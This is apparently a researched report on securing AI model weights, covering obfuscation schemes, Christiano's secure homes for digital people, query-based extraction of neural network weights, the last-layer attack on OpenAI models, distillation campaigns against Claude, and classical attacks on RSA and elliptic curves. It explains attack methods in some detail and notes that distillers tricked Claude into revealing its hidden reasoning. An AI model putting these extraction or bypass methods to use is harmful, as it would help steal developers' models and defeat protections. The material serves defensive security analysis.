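Buterin puts the running time of the best-founded obfuscation schemes above λ^10, where λ is the security parameter, typically 100 or 120. At λ = 100, λ^10 is 10^20. A trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. If obfuscation multiplied this work by 10^20, a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take about six million years to write one token. The true figure may be worse, since Buterin (2026) says in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that running one of these schemes at all would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

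Much of this computation comes from building iO out of functional encryption, a method that lets a key holder learn one function of the encrypted data. The usual conversion runs the encryption procedure inside itself once for each input bit. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace this nesting with matrix multiplications and estimate that the step becomes at least 2^118 times faster. It now takes less than 10^-31 per cent of the total time, so further gains have to come from the functional encryption itself. In late July 2026, Buterin still considered Diamond iO infeasible, though perhaps only a few optimisations away from some uses.

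The software was also incomplete when Suegami (2025) described it in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*. It hid a single built-in key rather than a whole program, and Suegami warned that its settings might provide less security than assumed. The project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 input bits, enough for an eight-character question, for the third quarter of 2026.

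Diamond iO also relies on evasive LWE, one of the assumptions for which Hsieh and colleagues found counterexamples. Suegami answers that rounding, or a more carefully designed component, prevents the attacks. This may be right, but a developer using Diamond iO would be relying on a repair to a recent assumption to keep its weights secret.

A third approach, local mixing, uses neither lattices nor bilinear maps. As Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, the obfuscator first rewrites the program with reversible gates, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. It then adds junk gates and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing. According to *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026), the method's security rests on a fairly weak obfuscation property for random circuits and a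 pseudorandomness assumption. Like AES, local mixing has no reduction to a well-studied problem, but it lacks AES's long record of surviving attacks. Buterin calls it a "wild and risky bet" after many failed attempts at similar schemes. Its designers hope that AI can compress decades of testing into a few years.

### Limiting how often the user can run the model

Functional encryption could let the developer control each question without special hardware. The developer encrypts the weights once and gives the file to the user. For each question q, the developer issues a key for the function "run the model on q", and the user learns the answer but not the weights. The scheme of Jain and colleagues stays secure even if users pool their keys. But the developer has to take part in every question, which obfuscation was supposed to avoid.

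A one-time program, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced in 2008, works on a single input and then becomes useless. The developer scrambles the program so that each input bit needs one of two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. A simple device holds each pair and destroys one key when it releases the other. The scheme uses only symmetric encryption, so Shor's algorithm doesn't break it, but a thief who opens the devices gets both keys. The scrambled program is also enormous. If each of the 2 × 10^12 operations for one token took 100 logic gates at 32 bytes each, the program would take up 6,400 TB, and the developer would have to send a new one for the next token.

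Quantum copy protection, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2009, would prevent users from duplicating the program. The developer would encode the program in a quantum state, which users can't copy unless they already know the state. Users would need a quantum computer that could preserve the state and run the model without destroying it, and no existing machine comes close to this. Copy protection can't work for a function that users can learn from its outputs, and the black-box ideal is impossible for quantum programs too.

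### Secure homes for digital people

In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers whether these tools might protect a digital person, a mind that runs as software. Anyone who obtained the person's code could run many copies of them in horrible conditions. Christiano asks whether cryptography could let digital people control their surroundings and prevent unauthorised copying, even on an enemy's hardware.

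The person first designs a virtual home, where they decide what they see and hear and can pause themselves at any time. They then obfuscate themselves and the home together. Since iO applies to a fixed circuit and a life is a long computation, Christiano obfuscates only a controller that advances it one step at a time:

1. The controller checks its own signature on the person's encrypted state.
2. It decrypts the state and computes the next moment from the new input.
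3. It encrypts and signs the new state, and returns it with whatever the person chose to say.

The operator can stop the program but can't read or edit the person's thoughts. Christiano put the slowdown at around 10^10, much less than Buterin's λ^10 would suggest. He hoped to reduce it by obfuscating only a small controller and leaving most of the work to methods that need less computation. He would not be surprised if the final slowdown were a factor of 2, but he also found 10,000 plausible.

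Even if the cryptography holds, the home has other weaknesses. An attacker could try trillions of inputs to find a software bug, or persuade the person to reveal their own code. The attacker could also save a snapshot and replay it with a billion approaches until one worked, and the person would remember none of the failed attempts.

To stop this rewinding, Christiano adds a small trusted device that numbers and signs each input. The controller refuses any input without the right number. Devices that hold two secrets and reveal only one would also work. Before each step, the controller hashes the input and a list of 100 fresh devices for the next step into 100 bits. Each bit determines which secret the operator must obtain from one of the current devices. A different input at the same step would give a different hash, so at least one device would have to reveal its other secret.

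A small quantum computer might replace the trusted devices by holding a secret that nobody can copy. Christiano thought that, with some new research, this idea had at least an 85% chance of working. It would protect the person only after they set up the secret, and it would fail against an attacker whose quantum computer could run the entire home.

Some readers objected that a captor could still delete the person, or cut off all contact and leave them in solitary confinement. The reply was that a captor who can't exploit someone has little reason to run them, and that not being run is better than being tortured. This is convincing if the captor wants labour or information, but it doesn't help if the captor is content to destroy the person. The protection against rewinding makes that threat worse, because it also blocks backups. To restore a backup, a rescuer would need every signed input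 since it was made, and the captor probably has the only record of those inputs.

Others asked why a digital person wouldn't run on their own hardware. That would be the first choice, but people who wanted to talk to friends at a reasonable speed might have to live close together on somebody else's machines. Another reader thought the effort was wasted because an aligned superintelligence could solve the problem better or forbid such abuse. A more technical objection is that, even if the obfuscation is perfect, an attacker could train a model on what the person says and use it to predict how they would respond to being rewound.

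## How much of a secret model can be recovered from its answers?

A model has to give readable answers that depend on its weights, even if it is perfectly obfuscated, runs in protected hardware or computes on encrypted numbers. If the network is small, an attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the exact outputs can recover nearly every weight. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) points out that work on private inference often assumes the answers reveal little, which is false for these small networks. Researchers have recovered only the last layer of commercial language models. But a competitor can copy much of a model's behaviour without learning any of its weights, and in 2026 Anthropic and three US agencies reported large campaigns to do this.

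### Finding where the slope changes

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treat a neural network as a cipher. AES alternates steps that mix a whole block of data with small non-linear steps, and a network alternates matrix multiplications with an activation function. In both, the non-linear part is public and the secret (the key or the weights) is in the rest. Cryptographers design ciphers to withstand an attacker who chooses messages and sees their encryptions. Nobody designs networks that way, so it would be surprising if they resisted such an attack.

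The attack works on networks that use the ReLU activation. Suppose one neuron computes max(0, 2x − y − 1) and the output layer multiplies the result by 3. The neuron switches on or off where 2x − y = 1, and the network's output bends along that line. Between bends, the output is a plane. An attacker can measure its slope in each direction by changing one input slightly and seeing how much the output changes. Suppose that near the point (1, 1), the other neurons together contribute a slope of 1 in the x direction and 4 in the y direction.

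| Side of the bend | Slope in x | Slope in y |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron off | 1 | 4 |
| Neuron on | 7 | 1 |
| Difference | 6 | −3 |

The difference, (6, −3), is three times the neuron's weights, (2, −1). Since the bend passes through (1, 1), it lies along the line 6x − 3y = 3. The attacker can't tell that the developer stored a 3 in the output layer, but max(0, 6x − 3y − 3) gives the same result for every input. Once the attacker has found every neuron in a layer, they can calculate what the layer does and repeat the attack on the next one.

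The slopes don't show which side of the bend is the "on" side. A neuron that added (−6, 3) on the other side would produce the same bend. Each neuron therefore has one unknown sign, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 possible combinations of signs. In general, the 2020 attack had to search through all of them, so beyond the first layer it worked only on layers with at most a few tens of neurons.

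Within that limit, the attack was very accurate. Carlini and colleagues extracted a network with 100,480 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, in under an hour with about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can enter any numbers, and sees the output with 64-bit precision.

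### Larger networks and less informative answers

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues showed how to find the signs without the search. They nudge the input so that one neuron's value changes much more than the others'. If the neuron is off, ReLU blocks the change, and if it is on, the change reaches the output. By repeating this at about 200 points per neuron, they found all the signs in a network with eight layers of 256 neurons in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

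That test started from weights already known up to their signs, but in practice, attacks had stalled after the third layer. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was partly because they mistook bends from deeper layers for bends in the layer under attack. By filtering out the deeper layers' bends, Liu and colleagues carried out the first complete extraction in polynomial time. However, their eight-layer networks had only eight neurons per layer, and the copies were accurate on 73% of the input space.

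Many services return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat", which hides the slopes. An attacker can still find the boundary where the label flips. This boundary changes direction only where it crosses a neuron's bend, so following it reveals some of the bends. The first attack of this kind, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), handled at most four neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reported extracting 935,370 parameters from an image classifier.

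*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) points out that the experiment behind the larger figure found the signs by reading the network's internal values, which a real attacker couldn't see. The method may also fail to scale. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that neurons that are always on can make the work grow exponentially with depth.

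Ito and colleagues then extracted trained networks with up to six hidden layers of 16 neurons, using only the labels the networks returned. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. The largest networks have about 14,000 parameters and took roughly 106 billion queries each, or 7.5 million per parameter. At a thousand queries a second, each extraction would take more than three years. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up one slow step, sorting the bends by neuron, by several orders of magnitude. But that step is offline computation, and most of the queries in Ito and colleagues' attack are used to find the bends.

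*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several other obstacles that language models present. Users enter words, which they can't change by a tiny amount. The models have attention and normalisation layers that the older attacks can't handle, and their activation functions are often smooth, with no bends. They are also far larger and give less precise outputs.

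Researchers removed some of these obstacles in 2026, at least for isolated parts of a model. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* measures the curvature of the output instead of looking for bends. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* recovers a single attention head of width d with a number of queries proportional to d², and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* extends this work to several heads.

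In December, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a whole transformer block with attention, normalisation and a feed-forward network in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. The block had over a million parameters, but they needed fewer than half a million queries because each answer was a vector of 256 numbers. The attack worked even when the block calculated with 16-bit numbers, although the copy's relative error rose to as much as 0.8%.

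| Attack | Network | Parameters | What the attacker sees | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | One layer of 128 neurons | 100,480 | Exact output | Whole network |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Eight layers of 256 | 1.2 million | Exact output | Signs only |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Four layers, 832 neurons | 935,370 | Label | Whole network, with internal access for the signs |
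| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Eight layers of 8 | About 25,000 | Exact output | Almost all weights |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Six layers of 16 | About 14,000 | Label | All neurons except those almost never on |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | One transformer block | 1,049,088 | Exact output vector | Whole block |

The transformer result is the closest to a language model but still far from one. Zheng and colleagues tested synthetic blocks, chose arbitrary vectors as inputs and saw each block's output directly. A user of a commercial model can enter only tokens and sees only the combined result of dozens of successive blocks. A trillion-parameter model is also about a million times larger than the blocks they tested.

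### The last layer of a language model

The 2024 attack by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues avoided most of these obstacles by starting at the output. In its last step, a language model multiplies a hidden vector v by a tall matrix W to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, so the scores are z = Wv. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, v has 4,096 entries and z has 32,000. The 32,000 scores therefore contain at most 4,096 independent numbers.

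The table shows what this reveals for a toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of length 2. The attacker sees only the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Scores when v = (3, 1) | Scores when v = (1, 2) | Scores when v = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The third column of scores equals the first minus the second. Any further column would also be a combination of those two, so the attacker concludes that the hidden vector has length 2. In general, n sets of scores placed side by side form a matrix Q = WV, where the columns of V are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q, its number of independent columns, can't exceed the length of v, and with enough varied prompts it usually equals that length.

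Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead uses singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much each independent direction contributes. The contributions drop sharply after the last real direction, and the number of directions before the drop estimates the hidden dimension. This estimate was within 1 of the true value for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

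The first two columns of scores also reveal W, up to a linear transformation. Together they form the matrix WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are (3, 1) and (1, 2). The attacker knows WG but not G, and no number of further queries would fully determine G. A model with last layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹v would give the same scores, because (WG)(G⁻¹v) = Wv.

The final normalisation narrows this down by giving all the hidden vectors the same length, so they lie on a sphere and the scores lie on an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) shows on a toy model that fitting the ellipsoid determines W up to a rotation or reflection, and that no more of W can be recovered from the scores.

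Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested the attack, with OpenAI's permission, on models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
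| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions. These prices no longer apply, because OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack had relied on options that let users adjust tokens' scores and, in its cheapest form, see the resulting probabilities.

A thief would not have gained much from the layer. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the layer contains about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. The hidden dimension is harder to conceal than the weights. When Khilar added noise to a toy model's scores, the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the dimension was still clear when the noise was as large as the scores.

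In 2024 there was no obvious way to continue to the layer below. Khilar argues that this is partly because the outputs don't contain the necessary information. In the toy model, the inputs used only 8 of 64 possible directions, which left 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix free to change without affecting any output. A thief's copy could do without those weights too, so the finding offers developers only limited reassurance. Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing vectors that exercise the whole block, which users of a commercial model can't do. They also describe earlier extractions of combined attention and feed-forward layers as limited to small synthetic models.

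### Copying behaviour through distillation

A competitor who wants a model's abilities may not care about its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The new model has its own weights, and possibly a different architecture, but it learns to give similar answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models without permission. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account on average. By September, a new Anthropic report described nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba,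 Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, between May and July 2026, to Alibaba.

The US government made similar accusations that month. In a joint advisory on distillation (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The published counts can't establish that it is the core of their strategy, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the counts don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's wider AI sector.

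Developers have responded by blocking accounts and by showing users less. A model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for training another model, so Anthropic normally shows only a summary of it. Some of the campaigns nevertheless tricked Claude into revealing the reasoning itself. The agencies describe companies that get around blocks by spreading their requests over cloud providers, resellers and proxies, and switching automatically when one route closes. These companies also test the answers for signs of countermeasures, according to the agencies. The agencies' advisory recommends defences to AI companies, and Anthropic has called for coordinated action by industry and governments.

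Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a 2 TB file but do little against distillation. At four bytes a token, a billion tokens take up 4 GB, or 0.2% of the file. Even RAND's SL4 limit of about 5% of the file's size per year would allow 25 billion tokens. A developer sells the model's answers, so it can't lower the limit much further without turning away customers.

Distillation still gives a competitor less than theft would. The competitor needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough computing power to train it, and the result may be weaker than the original. Anthropic warns that it is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Someone who steals the weights gets the exact model at once, including abilities that nobody thought to ask it about. Distillation also requires access to the model while it is running, so it doesn't help a thief who has only an encrypted file. (How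 quickly a secret model loses its value as competitors catch up is a separate question.)

### Can hard problems protect the answers?

A single neuron is easy to learn from its answers, but learning some larger networks is a problem that nobody can solve efficiently, like the problems encryption relies on. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network with one hidden layer, even if the inputs come from a normal distribution and the answers contain only a little random noise. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) covers networks with two hidden layers whose answers contain no noise.

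Proofs like these typically work by hiding a cryptographic secret in the weights. In the earlier toy version of learning with errors, the key was (7, 4), and the task was to find it from random pairs (a₁, a₂) and the matching values of 7a₁ + 4a₂ + e modulo 1,000. A layer of ReLU neurons can produce a sawtooth function, which imitates how numbers wrap round at 1,000. The key then becomes part of the network's weights. At realistic sizes, anyone who could learn to predict this network from random examples would have solved learning with errors.

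The theorems rule out an efficient method that recovers every network of a given kind, but a trained language model may be one of the easy ones. They can't prove that a single fixed model is hard to recover, because a program with the weights built into it could print them efficiently, and such a program exists even if nobody outside the company knows it. They also describe how the difficulty grows with size, so they don't give a security level in bits for a 2 TB model.

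An attacker who chooses the inputs may also avoid the difficulty. In the toy example, they could enter (100, 0) and get 700 plus a small error, which reveals the 7, and then enter (0, 100) to get the 4. Canales-Martínez and colleagues make the same point about a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, which shows that deciding whether a network of three neurons fits a fixed list of examples is NP-complete. The theorem doesn't apply to the attacks on ReLU networks because the attacker chooses the queries.

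Choosing the inputs doesn't always help an attacker copy a network. A network can imitate any logic circuit, including one that encrypts with AES under a fixed key. If users could enter only zeros and ones and AES is secure, no feasible number of queries would let them predict the remaining outputs. This network is hard to copy because its outputs look random. But a language model is useful because its answers follow patterns that people can recognise, and distillation works because another model can learn those patterns.

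One remaining obstacle does resemble a problem that cryptographers use. Developers often store weights with only 4 or 8 bits each. In principle, this could let an attacker who knows WG find W itself, because almost every other choice of G would give weights outside the small set of allowed values. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues note that such problems are NP-hard in general and that similar ones underlie a class of public-key encryption, but that this particular problem may not be hard on every instance. Training selects weights for how well they predict text, so nothing ensures that the resulting instance is hard.

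## How far have classical attacks weakened the ciphers in use today?

An attacker who has only an encrypted copy of a model can't query it, so to read the weights they have to break AES or the public-key scheme that protects the data key. Classical attacks, which run on ordinary computers, set new records against RSA in 2026 but left keys of the usual size far out of reach. An AI system also improved the best attack on a shortened version of AES, but this doesn't affect the full cipher. Elliptic curves are the main worry. Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They haven't named the schemes, but the advice that followed suggests that 256-bit curves are affected.

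### How the number field sieve works

To break RSA, an attacker normally has to factor N, the public product of two secret primes. The fastest factoring methods look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N.

| x | x² − 1,649 | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 32 | 2⁵ |
| 42 | 115 | 5 × 23 |
| 43 | 200 | 2³ × 5² |

None of the differences is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400, which is 80². The attacker therefore multiplies 41 by 43, which gives 1,763, or 114 modulo 1,649. 114² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649, so 1,649 divides their difference, which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. It divides neither 34 nor 194, so it must share a factor with each. Euclid's method for finding common factors quickly shows that 34 and 1,649 share the factor 17, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

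The row for 42 is useless unless the prime 23 turns up in another row. At realistic sizes, nearly every row contains a large prime like this, and the attacker must search an enormous number of candidates for the few with only small prime factors. This search, called sieving, is easy to divide among many computers. The attacker then solves a huge system of linear equations to find rows whose product is a square. Factoring the 250-digit number RSA-250 in 2020 took 2,450 core-years (years of work for one processor core) of sieving and 250 of solving the equations, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

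The number field sieve, the fastest published method for large N, also uses a second number system, built from the root of a polynomial. This makes the numbers in the table much smaller, so more of them have only small prime factors. The running time is roughly

L(N) = exp( (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ),

where (64/9)^(1/3) is about 1.92. This grows faster than any polynomial in the length of N but much more slowly than an exponential. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes factoring about a billion times harder, whereas adding just 30 bits to a symmetric key has the same effect on exhaustive search. RSA therefore needs much longer keys than AES.

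For decades the formula relied on unproven assumptions about how often the numbers have only small prime factors. In November 2026 Cogentic, an AI system built by Google, proved that an algorithm can factor every whole number in time of this general form. The previous best proven result, from 1992, had an exponent of 1/2 instead of 1/3 (Faisal, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, 2026). The proof doesn't make factoring faster in practice. Charles Guillemet of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger pointed out that it leaves the recommended RSA key lengths unchanged (BigGo Finance, *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA*, 2026).

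### Two records in sixteen days

RSA Security published a list of numbers in 1991 and challenged anyone to factor them. Some are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, so RSA-896 is only slightly larger than RSA-270.

| Number | Bits | Factored | By | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | Six researchers | 2,700 core-years |
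| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | Eric Lu, Cognition | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | Stephen Weis, Anthropic, with Claude | About 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-270 | 895 | November 2026 | Eric Lu, Cognition | Not given |

After Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had apparently not used AI, but a later account by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits GPUs and AI agents. Sixteen days after Lu's announcement, Weis published both factors of RSA-896, the next record, in *RSA-896* (2026). According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, the computation took ten days on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs.

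Neither record needed a new algorithm. AI helped adapt CADO-NFS, the program behind the 2020 record, to run on GPUs. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that record, told Scientific American that factoring RSA-260 should take about three times as much work as factoring RSA-250, or roughly 8,000 core-years. By that estimate, each GPU did the work of about 600 cores.

The formula gives an idea of how far this is from breaking a key in use. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, works it out as follows:

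1. For an 896-bit number, L(N) is about 2^81.9.
2. For a 2,048-bit number, it is about 2^116.9.
3. The ratio is 2^35, so RSA-2048 is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder.
4. Multiplying by 30 GPU-years gives roughly 10^12 GPU-years.

A million GPUs would take a million years. This estimate is rough, because the formula ignores smaller terms and the linear equations become too large for the memory of ordinary machines. The formula fits the latest records fairly well, predicting that RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, compared with a reported factor of 2.2. But those two numbers differ by only 34 bits, so the match is weak evidence that the formula holds over a jump of 1,152 bits.

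The move to GPUs reduced the number of processors needed by a factor of about 600, or nine bits. It would take nearly four more improvements of that size to make RSA-2048 as easy to break as RSA-896 is now. Without a better algorithm, that seems unlikely to happen soon.

RSA-1024 is about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, so factoring it would take about 900 GPU-years. Lu put the cost of factoring RSA-260 at about $400,000, or $30,000 per GPU-year. At that rate, breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost around $27 million. Standards bodies withdrew their approval of such keys long ago, but an eavesdropper may still have old recordings that depend on them. In November, cryptographers working with Google DeepMind's AI agents proposed a way to attack many 1,024-bit keys together. The preparation would take about as much computation as breaking one key, and each further key would then take about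 one-thirtieth as much. Nobody has implemented this method yet, according to Antipov (2026) in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*.

### Forging signatures without factoring

Cryptographers had generally assumed that forging an RSA signature required factoring the key's modulus, N. In September 2026, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key without factoring N.

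In its simplest form, an RSA signature on a number m is a number s such that sᵉ = m modulo N, where e is part of the public key. Only the holder of the private key can easily find s. Suppose N = 55 and e = 3. The signature on 2 is 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which is 2 modulo 55. The signature on 3 is 42. An attacker who has both signatures can multiply them to get 756, which is 41 modulo 55, and 41 is a valid signature on 6.

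To apply this trick at scale, the attacker first asks the signer to sign about 4 billion chosen values, then uses a variant of the number field sieve to relate a new message to the values already signed. Cryptographers proposed the idea in 2007, but nobody had demonstrated it on a key of this size. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* puts the work at 2^65 operations, or 1,380 core-years, compared with 500,000 to 1 million core-years for factoring the same key.

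The researchers estimate that the same approach lowers the security level of a 2,048-bit key to 90 bits and of a 4,096-bit key to 119 bits. RSA-2048 is usually rated at about 112 bits. Forging would therefore be roughly 4 million times easier than factoring, but still about 30 million times harder than the attack they carried out.

The attacker also needs a signer that will process whatever number they send. Most signing software first hashes the message and adds padding in a fixed format, which stops the attacker from choosing the number. Some blind-signature systems skip this because the signer isn't supposed to see what it signs. One is Privacy Pass, which lets people prove they are legitimate users without identifying themselves. An attacker would need 2^43 signatures to attack its 2,048-bit keys, according to OpenNET's *Метод атаки, значительно сокращающий ресурсы для подделки цифровых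 подписей RSA* (2026). A server that answered a thousand requests a second would take about 280 years to supply them.

The San Diego team wrote its code by hand, used no GPUs and predicted that AI would reduce the resources needed. Within weeks, two Google DeepMind agents repeated the attack using 391 core-years. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments without manual debugging. The computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, compared with five months for the original. Antipov attributes the improvement mainly to better code and organisation. However, the agents had an easier target: a software simulation of the signing device and a test problem that they knew in advance. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that 2,048-bit and larger keys remain secure.

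The follow-up also showed that padding doesn't always help. A caller using PKCS#11, a common programming interface for hardware security modules (HSMs), can sometimes supply much of the block to be signed. If the caller controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes in a 1,024-bit block, the padding no longer makes the attack harder. The attack doesn't apply if the module computes the hash itself.

For a developer protecting weights, the method matters mainly as a threat to those modules. Basic RSA uses the same calculation to sign and to decrypt, so the method should also work on a wrapped data key. An intruder who could make an HSM perform billions of raw RSA operations might unwrap data keys years after losing access, without ever learning the private key. A module that rejects anything without valid padding would prevent this. AMD's processor certificates, which use 4,096-bit RSA, are not exposed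 in the same way, because outsiders can't choose what AMD signs.

### Why a 256-bit curve gives 128 bits of security

Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys because nobody has published anything like the number field sieve for well-chosen curves. The sieve works because many whole numbers break up into small primes, and points on these curves don't break up in a similarly useful way. The best published attacks are therefore generic, meaning they only add points and check whether two results match.

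Consider the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, which has 19 points, including a special one that acts as zero. Let P = (5, 1) and Q = (0, 6). The attacker wants the secret number k for which Q = kP, and computes combinations of P and Q until two of them coincide:

- 3P + 2Q = (6, 14)
- 10P + Q = (6, 14)

Since Q = kP, this means that 3 + 2k = 10 + k modulo 19, so k = 7.

A match comes surprisingly early, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. With t combinations there are about t²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/n if the curve has n points. The attacker can therefore expect a match when t is close to √n, which is about 2^128 steps for a 256-bit curve and about 2^192 for P-384. More precisely, the average is 1.25 × √n steps, and treating each point and its mirror image as the same reduces it to 0.89 × √n. A method that John Pollard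 published in 1978 avoids storing all the points.

Victor Shoup proved unconditionally in 1997 that no generic method, meaning one that ignores the curve's formula, can do much better than √n. A much faster attack would have to use that formula, and nobody has proved that impossible.

### Three announcements in December 2026

On 2 December, the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and issued technical guidance with the call. It told operators of classified and military networks to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Examples include elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the EdDSA signature scheme, and pairing-based cryptography, which uses special curves. For systems that can't yet move to post-quantum signatures, the NSA recommended 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed algorithms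 as broken or weakened. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise found no official claim that current encryption had been broken.

The following day, UK officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The same day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) set out a plan to stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 keys, which they use to sign the certificates that identify websites, from 15 March 2027. Chrome will show a full-page warning to anyone who visits a site whose certificate depends on such a key.

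While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on, according to a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but aren't an immediate threat to the public. They also say the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Otto had linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's papers on lattices, which came out a day or so earlier, but the companies say the two are unrelated.

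The statement doesn't identify the affected schemes. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they haven't published the resources an attack would require. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. However, they warn that others besides American laboratories are doing research. Someone else could find the same weaknesses and keep them secret.

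### Which algorithms are affected?

Within hours of the NSA releasing its guidance, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from it that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and X25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). The NSA's list of algorithms to look for excludes P-256 from the acceptable curves and names EdDSA, which usually runs on a close relative of X25519. Pairing-based cryptography mostly uses groups of about 2^256 points as well. RSA is not on the list, and the NSA recommends it as a stopgap.

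Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a large advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA did not mention one.

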